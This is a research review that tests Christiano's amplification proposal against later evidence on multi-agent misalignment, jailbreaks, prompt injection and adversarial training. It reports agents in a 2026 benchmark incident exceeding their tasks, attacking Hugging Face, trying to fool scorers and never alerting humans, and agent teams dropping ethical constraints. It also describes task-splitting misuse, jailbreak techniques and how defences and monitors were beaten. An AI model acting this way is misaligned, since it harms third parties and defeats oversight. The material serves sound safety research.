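Christiano had once described to Yudkowsky a group of people who each live for a day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argued that agents can apply their values only to things they understand. For example, the members might know arithmetic and be able to learn algebra in a day, while the group has invented an advanced method for training neural networks. Even if the members were allowed to depart from their instructions, they couldn't tell whether the group was using the method for good or evil.

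Christiano agreed that aligned parts weren't enough, but argued that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures. He planned to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in ways that increased their ability without introducing any, and repeat. He conceded that the plan would fail if ability could grow only through misaligned optimisation. He thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can split up intellectual work, and he wanted to test this on simple tasks where their intuitions differed. When a commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressures already, he answered that removing them was the goal. He said the pressures he was still struggling with included "memetic" selection, meaning selection among the ideas that agents copy from one another.

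This reply supplies the narrower assumption that Yudkowsky had asked for, but using it requires someone to recognise harmful optimisation when every step looks harmless, and Christiano said the theory for doing that was missing. Later work also supports Yudkowsky's basic point. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible, though the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

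### Harmful tasks made of innocent requests

A malicious user can combine models that are each safe alone to do harmful work. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an experiment in which the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus could write the code but refused to include a flaw. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, was willing but usually couldn't write code that worked. When Opus wrote a secure program and Llama then added the flaw, the attack succeeded in 43 percent of 300 cases, according to a GPT-4 judge, while neither model alone got much above 3 percent.

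Llama was safe only because it lacked skill, which does not make it corrigible. Jones and colleagues also tested a setup closer to amplification, in which one model did both parts of the work. Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet never succeeded, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku succeeded 3 percent of the time. Pairing different Claude models raised the rate to 4 percent at most. These low rates are only mildly reassuring, because one of the two steps was openly harmful and the models could simply refuse it.

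Later tests remove the openly harmful step. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits each of 253 harmful tasks into three to nine requests, so that no single request contains everything that makes the task harmful. Three safety classifiers then checked that each request looked innocent on its own. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes a harder version in which every other request is unrelated and harmless. A monitor that follows the whole sequence may still catch the attack, because an agent often does something suspicious, such as accessing credentials, several requests before the harm is complete. But it may need to follow several agents at once. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed to stop attacks of this kind.

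Attackers already use the method. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out.

The difficulty for meta-execution is that showing each agent only a small piece of the input also hides the purpose of the work. Still, these attacks don't directly test Christiano's premise, because a malicious person chose the goal and arranged how the task was split. In Christiano's scheme, the agents that split the task are corrigible. The attacks also get around the refusal of harmful requests, which is a different property from corrigibility. A perfectly corrigible group might help a malicious user if that user were in charge.

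### The same model alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, ran a closer test, in which nobody tried to get around the models' safety training. They gave the same model 12 business tasks, sometimes as a single agent and sometimes as a team of agents with different roles. Ten tasks asked for consulting proposals and drew on cases of US regulators acting against companies. One task was to increase a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had tried to do through discrimination. The other two tasks asked for software, such as a system for deciding which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, where cutting costs meant missing more cases.

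Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents met business goals better than a single agent but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. On an ethics scale from 1 to 7, the teams' proposals scored 2.92 points lower. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams also found a gap.

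Specialists in the teams focused on their own parts of the problem and dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole. Agents that refused to take part stopped receiving emails, while the others kept improving the proposal. Simple forms of review did not fully correct these failures.

This is good evidence that a team can lose its members' good behaviour even without an attacker, though the experiment measured ethical conduct rather than corrigibility. A team that writes a ruthless plan may still be honest with its client and accept correction. The single agents weren't faultless. They scored 5.16 on a task about painkiller sales, where the teams scored 3.42. Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model shows the gap. But the final proposal came from the agents that went along with the request rather than those that refused, which is a small example of the selection Christiano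 feared.

### The message board of July 2026

Selection of this kind happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text, the flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they all had access to the same store of software packages. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began using folder names in the store to ask others for help.

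*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to learn how the benchmark scored their work so that they could cheat.

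The records show several behaviours spreading among the agents. When one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation in the attack rose from about 20 percent of the agents on the board to more than 90 percent. Working habits also spread. One agent made itself a personal mailbox because the main message list had become too long, and hours later another agent looked at a mailbox of this kind and copied the idea. An earlier mailbox had received no messages, but the second agent's eventually held 124 entries.

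A mistaken belief about scoring may have mattered more than any technique. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. They thought this was useless because a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting these flags. The board's founder passed the belief on to a successor, which directed hundreds of agents in projects to fool the imagined scorer. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats such episodes as cultural evolution, in which agents transmit ideas and skills without making full copies of themselves.

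Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". A scan of about 1,300 records found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried. Agents occasionally restrained each other. One asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it.

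Nobody had shown that each of these agents was corrigible on its own, and there are good reasons to doubt it. About 95 percent were instances of a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. As Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually ready to join in. The agents also had the same goal and mostly the same model, so they might have behaved alike without much influence from one another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to others.

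The incident is better evidence about what the group added to its members' existing faults. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others, which an agent working alone couldn't have done. The evidence on motives is weaker because Wijk and colleagues had little time to check how GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents' reasons. They relied on that model to analyse most of the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack.

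### Spread under controlled conditions

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that ordinary agents with no impossible task to complete drifted towards antisocial behaviour just by interacting with others. Repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse, while reinforcing traits the model already had reduced it.

Harmful ideas may still be at a disadvantage. *Mind Viruses* (2026) evolved two harmless and two harmful ideas to spread between agents, and the harmful ones generally spread less easily. The harmful ideas worked on Google's Gemini, while the harmless ones also worked on a second model. In a less connected group, ideas that had evolved where every agent could contact every other often spread no further than the first agents they reached.

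Results from small groups may not hold for large ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction between models could strengthen their biases, create new ones or reverse their individual preferences, and that these effects didn't change in proportion to the number of agents. Amplification aims to approximate exponentially large groups, so testing a single agent or a team of ten may reveal little about how the final system behaves.

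Christiano's remedy is to apply his methods to whole groups, but voting helps only if the groups being compared haven't influenced one another. A vote among the agents on OpenAI's message board would almost certainly have approved the attack. Meta-execution would restrict the spread of harmful habits more directly, because it has no public board and a message reaches only agents that receive a pointer to it. But agents still have to share useful methods, and harmful habits can spread the same way.

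## Jailbreaks and prompt injection from 2023 to 2026

Researchers can measure how hard it is to find inputs that make a language model misbehave, whereas Christiano could only guess how hard it would be to find one that makes a human overseer fail. Amateurs, companies and governments have all searched for such inputs to language models. Expert attackers still succeed, but they now need hours to break some of the best-defended models, when a few minutes used to be enough.

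### Why the attacks work

Developers train language models to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. A harmful request brings these two behaviours into conflict, and Business Standard's *Explained*, a guide for general readers, describes jailbreaks as attempts to exploit the gap between them. The attacker combines the request with other things the model has learnt to do, such as role-playing, until the model is more likely to comply than refuse. Training makes refusal more likely, but no separate rule inside the model enforces it.

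Safety training also covers fewer situations than the model can handle. A model learns from text in many languages, formats and codes, while developers collect examples of refusal for a much narrower range of requests. If someone puts a request in an unusual form, the model may still understand it but fail to recognise it as something to refuse. A more capable model can understand more of these forms, so greater ability doesn't bring safety by itself. Glitch tokens have the opposite cause, because the model never learnt to read them.

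Prompt injection also works because the software around a model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web pages or files into one stream of tokens before the model answers. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has to learn to follow them, and text on a web page can imitate an instruction from the user. According to the website SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve the problem within the model, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions. OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

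### The first attacks and the first tests

Early jailbreaks were prompts that people wrote by trial and error and shared online. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which was meant to make ChatGPT ignore its safety rules. In 2024, Microsoft described Crescendo, a technique that starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards forbidden ones. It could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

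Academic researchers first tried to adapt their methods from image recognition. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in that field, simple algorithms that need little computation break defences far more effectively than any person can. Text is harder to attack this way because a program can change a pixel's brightness slightly but has to replace a whole token at a time, and small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. One well-known algorithm from 2023 uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people regularly did better than such algorithms by writing ordinary sentences.

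Automated attacks were slow and expensive, so researchers often tested their defences against fixed collections of old attacks. Others ran a general-purpose algorithm on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues judged this testing worse than that done in image recognition ten years earlier.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes an input, tries it, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next proposal.

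They used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient-based attacker calculates from the model's internal workings which changes of token would help.
- A reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that proposes attacks and receives further training on how well they work.
- A search attacker keeps the most promising attempts and has a language model produce variations on them.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition.

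Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12 defences. The table gives the success rate of the strongest automated attack that Nasr and colleagues reported against each defence.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for both |
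| Adds wording chosen by an algorithm to prevent harmful answers | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for all three |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
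| Uses a hidden test to see whether the input has hijacked the model | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| Uses a hidden test to see whether the input has hijacked the model | MELON | 95% |

The older, ready-made attacks in a standard prompt injection test succeeded much less often, as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign.

MELON is the closest of these defences to a comparison between copies. It runs the model once on the user's real request and once on a harmless substitute, with the same outside material both times. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user. The search attacker beat this check 76 percent of the time without being told it existed. When given the full design, it succeeded 95 percent of the time, because it found inputs that affected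 only the real run.

People were still the strongest attackers. On a subset of the tests, the search attacker succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human competitors found a successful attack in every case. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because it combines the efforts of a large group and compares them with one algorithm.

These results show that each defence can fail, but they give little information about how much work an attacker needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computing power, arguing that a defence which falls to a cluster of graphics processors in 24 hours doesn't offer the kind of security cryptography does. They also used different tests for different defences, so we can't use the rates to rank them. Other researchers have measured how much work it takes to attack commercial models.

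### Expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before and after release. Its experts act as attackers and share what they find with the developers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

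These attacks have become harder, at least in some cases. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, and the resulting jailbreak worked on 98 percent of requests. Jailbreaking the later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new, more complex attack, which worked on 89 percent of requests.

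If effort were proportional to the number of random questions someone would have to draw, this would add about five bits to the complexity of the simplest attack. But the figure compares only two systems, and the institute doesn't name them or say whether they came from the same company. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute found much less progress in others. The same was true of models whose weights anyone can download, because users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate filters. The attack took an expert seven hours, which is less than a working day, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

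Automation makes low success rates less of an obstacle. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, tests on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts, or about one in 29, and every model was vulnerable. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, published in The Indian Express, gives a reporter's eyewitness account of the institute's experts at work. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make a biological weapon, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied.

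### A price in dollars

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in several commercial models. The leaderboard belongs to FAR.AI, a research organisation that had earlier rated the risks of amplification. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 10⁸ ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had chosen.

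The test requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one area. To save money, the team tried each combination on a few requests first and ran all 360 only for those that did well.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
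|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower bound because the team found nothing whose price they could calculate.

Newer models weren't always safer. Among the combinations experts chose, ten were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had as many or more in the other four areas. Large differences between companies also weaken any claim about models in general. An attacker who can't break one company's model can switch to another's if that model is capable enough for the task.

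Christiano guessed that people making a slight effort would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. In these results, the expert's combinations succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those ratios are near the bottom of his range, but the random combinations already consisted of jailbreak techniques. The ratios would be far larger if the expert's combinations were compared with innocent questions picked at random.

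Many jailbreaks could exist even though 1,000 random combinations included none. If 0.3 percent of the 10⁸ combinations worked, or 300,000, a sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5 percent of the time. The expert's 500 further failed attempts make such a high rate less likely, but they don't rule out a smaller number of working combinations.

The scoring may also have hidden some successes. Timm and colleagues checked their automated scorers against human judgements and found that the scorers missed 23.6 percent of successful jailbreaks overall, and 33 percent in biology. If those misses are spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67 percent and fail to reach the threshold. The scorers wrongly counted only 2.3 percent of unsuccessful attempts as successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high.

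### Why the UK institute still broke GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI found none. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, explains much of the difference. OpenAI gave the institute information that a real attacker would not have: the exact wording of its safety policies, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and live reports of how its filters classified each message.

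With that access, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

FAR.AI's test was much easier to withstand. It used only fixed attacks, not methods that repeatedly query a model and adapt to its answers. Timm and colleagues excluded those methods because of their cost, but acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the strongest models. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. The timing may also matter, because FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6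 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026, after OpenAI had worked on blocking the jailbreaks the institute reported.

Information from inside the safeguards makes it much easier to search for an attack. An outsider whose request fails may learn only that something blocked it, while someone who can see each filter's result knows which layer stopped the attack and can work on that layer separately. The institute's tests therefore give a pessimistic estimate of the effort a real attacker would need, and FAR.AI's tests give an optimistic one.

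The same disagreement arose over the previous model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found one. The jailbreak drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search for jailbreaks on GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. The company tested the best universal jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 percent for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0 percent at first and none after OpenAI strengthened them. This repair resembles Christiano's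 plan to find the simplest attacks and strengthen the overseer against them, but the result covers only one attack and does not show whether the safeguards would stop others.

OpenAI reported further progress with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can make the newer model look better than it is, because attacker models wrote the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra also improved against attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation, which is better evidence of progress. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training.

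### Attacks spread over a conversation

The number of messages an attacker can send can change which models look safe. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models against single-message and multi-message attacks. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent with one message, and from 7.89 to 88.30 percent with several.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally secure against single-message attacks, which succeeded 2.19 and 2.74 percent of the time. In longer conversations, the success rates rose to 11.16 percent for Claude and 24.68 percent for GPT. The rates rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast without written reasoning. Turning on reasoning for Grok, with everything else in the test unchanged, lowered its rate in long conversations by about 45 points.

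A longer conversation gives the attacker more chances, but that can't be the whole explanation, because all three of Amazon's Nova models were easier to attack with a single message than over several. Presumably some models become more willing during a conversation, while others become more suspicious or handle the separate messages better. A low attack success rate on single messages therefore does not reliably predict how an overseer would behave in a long exchange.

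### Prompt injection and repeated attempts

Injection tests show more clearly how the risk grows when an attacker can make repeated attempts. For the release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic used a benchmark it had developed with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK institute and its US counterpart. According to TechFeed, the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios where agents write code, use software tools or operate a computer through its screen. The table combines TechFeed's figures with those in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, which quotes Anthropic's system card. A dash marks a figure that neither source gives.

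| Model | Attack success in one attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

An attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol than with fifteen on Opus 5. Models from the same company also differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed more than twice as often as Sol.

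These rates grow more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. At 3.1 percent per attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38 percent of the time, but the measured figure for Sol is 20 percent. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. If scenario s has a success rate of pₛ per attempt, the share of scenarios in which an attack works within k attempts is the average of

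1 − (1 − pₛ)ᵏ.

A low average success rate can hide a few situations in which the model is easy to hijack, and an attacker can look for those. If attacks succeeded 10 percent of the time in one scenario out of 50 and never in the others, the average for one attempt would be 0.2 percent, as for Opus 5. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would average only 1.6 percent across all the scenarios, but it would be 79 percent in the weak one.

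The comparison between models calls for some caution because Anthropic helped build the benchmark on which its own models did best, although outside organisations also took part. The attacks also come from an existing collection, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such a test may reveal little about how well a defence resists an attacker who studies it.

In an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks on the older Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The difference between that 4.7 percent and Opus 5's 0.2 percent does not measure progress between the two models, because the attacks and scenarios differ. Anthropic had replaced its previous injection benchmark because Claude models had come close to a perfect score on it. Models can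 be compared fairly only on the same test. On the later test, Opus 5 cut the 15-attempt rate from 5.5 to 2.0 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved on GPT-5.5.

How often attacks on an agent succeed can depend as much on its task as on its model. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent within 200. Extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1 percent. In a later test of agents that use a web browser, The Decoder reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If the true success rate were about 2 percent, a random sample of that size would still have a 7 percent chance of containing no successes.

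OpenAI has also had to replace its injection tests. By GPT-5.6, its models resisted almost every attack in one of its two older test sets, and the company dropped both sets with GPT-6 Astra. It now uses GPT-Red, a model it trained to find new attacks. The share of queries on which GPT-Red's injections through outside material succeeded fell from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent with Astra, about an 18-fold reduction. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the test may overstate how well the model would resist an unfamiliar attacker.

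Anthropic's models have continued to improve since Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a review of the system card for those two models, reports better resistance to injections hidden in outside material. It also describes a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, which too readily accepts claims of authorisation that it can't check. An attacker could exploit this by making a false claim as a user or placing one in a document the model reads.

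## Training models against attacks

The most direct response to an attack is to train the model on it. Christiano expected the weaknesses introduced by the learning process to remain after amplification. In February 2018 he listed three ways to deal with them: adversarial training, verification (proving that no input makes the model misbehave) and transparency (examining what happens inside the model).

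### What Christiano asked for

He wanted to rule out failures in which the model stays competent but works towards the wrong goal. He considered these less likely than mistakes of incompetence, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out every mistake of incompetence.

Amplification was supposed to supply the judge. An overseer much smarter than the model in training can probably recognise a catastrophic answer when it sees one, so the remaining task is to find a model that never gives such an answer. Write θ for the numbers that training adjusts, x for an input and L(θ, x) for how badly the model behaves on that input. Adversarial training aims for

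min over θ of [ max over x of L(θ, x) ].

The attacker finds the worst input for the current model, which is the maximum, and the developer then adjusts the model until it behaves well on the inputs found, which is the minimum. They take turns until the attacker finds no more inputs that make the model behave badly.

An attacker can search only some of the possible inputs, and training improves the worst case among those. The worst case over all inputs is at least as bad and may not have improved at all. Christiano imagined a case in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would find 24 failures, and a thousand times as much searching would find only ten more. A system in wide use meets far more situations than its developers can try, so it would eventually run into some of the failures they missed.

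He suggested several ways to make the attacker's job easier. The attacker could use tools that read the model's internal states, or could change those states directly instead of looking for an input that produces the same change. Developers could count it as a failure if the model merely reasoned in a way that would lead to catastrophe under other conditions. They could also use amplification to make the attacker smarter.

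Verification would remove the need to search, but proving anything about a large network is extremely hard, and nobody can write a formal definition of catastrophe. Christiano proposed using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition. Seven years later, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) noted that formal guarantees still covered only small models in toy settings. A drawback of transparency is that developers who train away every failure they can see inside a model may be left with the ones they can't understand.

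### The injury classifier

Christiano also proposed the project that first tested adversarial training directly in this line of work. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that a team at Redwood Research built to continue a story by one sentence without injuring any of the characters. One language model, trained on fan fiction, wrote candidate sentences. A classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any that it flagged as containing a new injury, and any injury it let through counted as a catastrophe. People can recognise injuries but can't easily define them in a program, and checking every sentence by hand would cost too much. A developer with a slow amplified overseer would face much the same problem.

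The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. Paid attackers then tried to write descriptions of injuries that it would miss, watching its score change as they edited. To get more training examples, the team had GPT-3 paraphrase the successful attempts. Finally, the team gave the attackers a better tool, which highlighted the words that most affected the score and offered replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score.

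Training on all these attacks roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. A doubling adds one bit to the complexity of the simplest attack, by the same rough conversion that gave five bits for the UK institute's biological jailbreaks. The final classifier resisted most attacks that had beaten earlier versions. Attacks developed against the final classifier worked nearly as well on those earlier versions, so training had mostly removed old weaknesses without creating new ones.

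Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Every version of the classifier, including the one never trained on attacks, missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious examples in a fresh test set. They missed so few mainly because the threshold was very strict, which also made the classifier reject about a quarter of the harmless examples. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, so the strict threshold did little harm on this task.

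The team later wrote, in a notice added to its announcement, that the tone had been too positive. It had hoped for a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, but fell well short. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier estimated a 0.10 percent chance of injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing".

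He also explained why the team had measured both attack times and ordinary errors. A model with a hidden aim might behave well until it meets a situation that is plainly not a test, or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that a test is unlikely to catch it. Attack times loosely measure protection against the first strategy, and ordinary errors against the second.

The team blamed several of its own choices. It retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, so attackers could keep reusing the same tricks. The classifier may have learnt to recognise the attackers' style of writing without getting better at recognising injuries. Most of the attacks were also borderline cases, because the team paid people to get the score as low as possible rather than to describe the worst injury they could.

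The choice of task also mattered. A small model that can't detect that a sentence implies an injury will fail whatever its goal, and Christiano had never expected to eliminate such failures. The project therefore shows that a simple version of adversarial training makes attacks modestly harder. It provides much less evidence about whether training can stop a capable model from pursuing the wrong goal.

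The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by labelling random examples would cost about $10,000, while an attacker with the tool could find one for about $8. That ratio, about 1,250, is slightly above the range of 10 to 1,000 that Christiano had guessed for people making a slight effort, though these attackers had a tool designed for finding failures.

### Attacks on internal states

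Other researchers have applied adversarial training to chat models, often by adding attack prompts to the training data. One such method, R2D2, uses an algorithm to find strings of tokens that make a model comply with harmful requests, then trains the model to refuse those requests even when the strings are present. The search takes a great deal of computation. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), R2D2 used about 6,500 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training on the same model.

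Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the search by attacking the model's internal states, as Christiano had suggested. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, written at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, had already developed the idea. The training is called "relaxed" because the attacker doesn't have to produce a real input.

Split the model into a first part f, which turns a text x into internal states, and a second part g, which turns those states into an answer. Let y be a refusal and ỹ a harmful answer. The attacker looks for a small change δ that minimises

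L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with the size of δ at most ε,

where L measures how far the model is from giving the stated answer. Training then adjusts the model to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y), so that it refuses even with the change in place. Internal states represent meaning more abstractly than individual words do, and one change to them might stand in for many different wordings. The limit ε is necessary because an attacker with unlimited control over the states could make any model say anything.

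The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the rates for refusal training combined with attacks on the model's internal states and input token embeddings.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
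| An algorithm searches for useful tokens (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| A similar search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

This method needed only nine times the computation of refusal training. On Llama 2 it did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. The side effects on Llama 3 were small. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent, and it still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests. If anything, the attack success rates are too high, because the automated scorer sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

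Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand, though with some difficulty. Experienced professional red teamers then did much better in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). They held conversations with four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, including one with this training. Up to three people could try each request, for at most 30 minutes each. The researchers could also run automated attacks on three of the versions, and on those the red teamers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

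Successful attacks took on average 17.3 minutes against the model trained against internal changes, and between 12 and 17 minutes against each of the other three. These averages leave out every attempt that failed within the time limit, so they are a poor guide to the hardest requests. About 92 percent of the successes took more than one message. The automated attacks used only one, and so did much of the training that developers gave models at the time. This is the weakness in the formula again, because the human attackers searched a part of the input space that the developers had mostly neglected.

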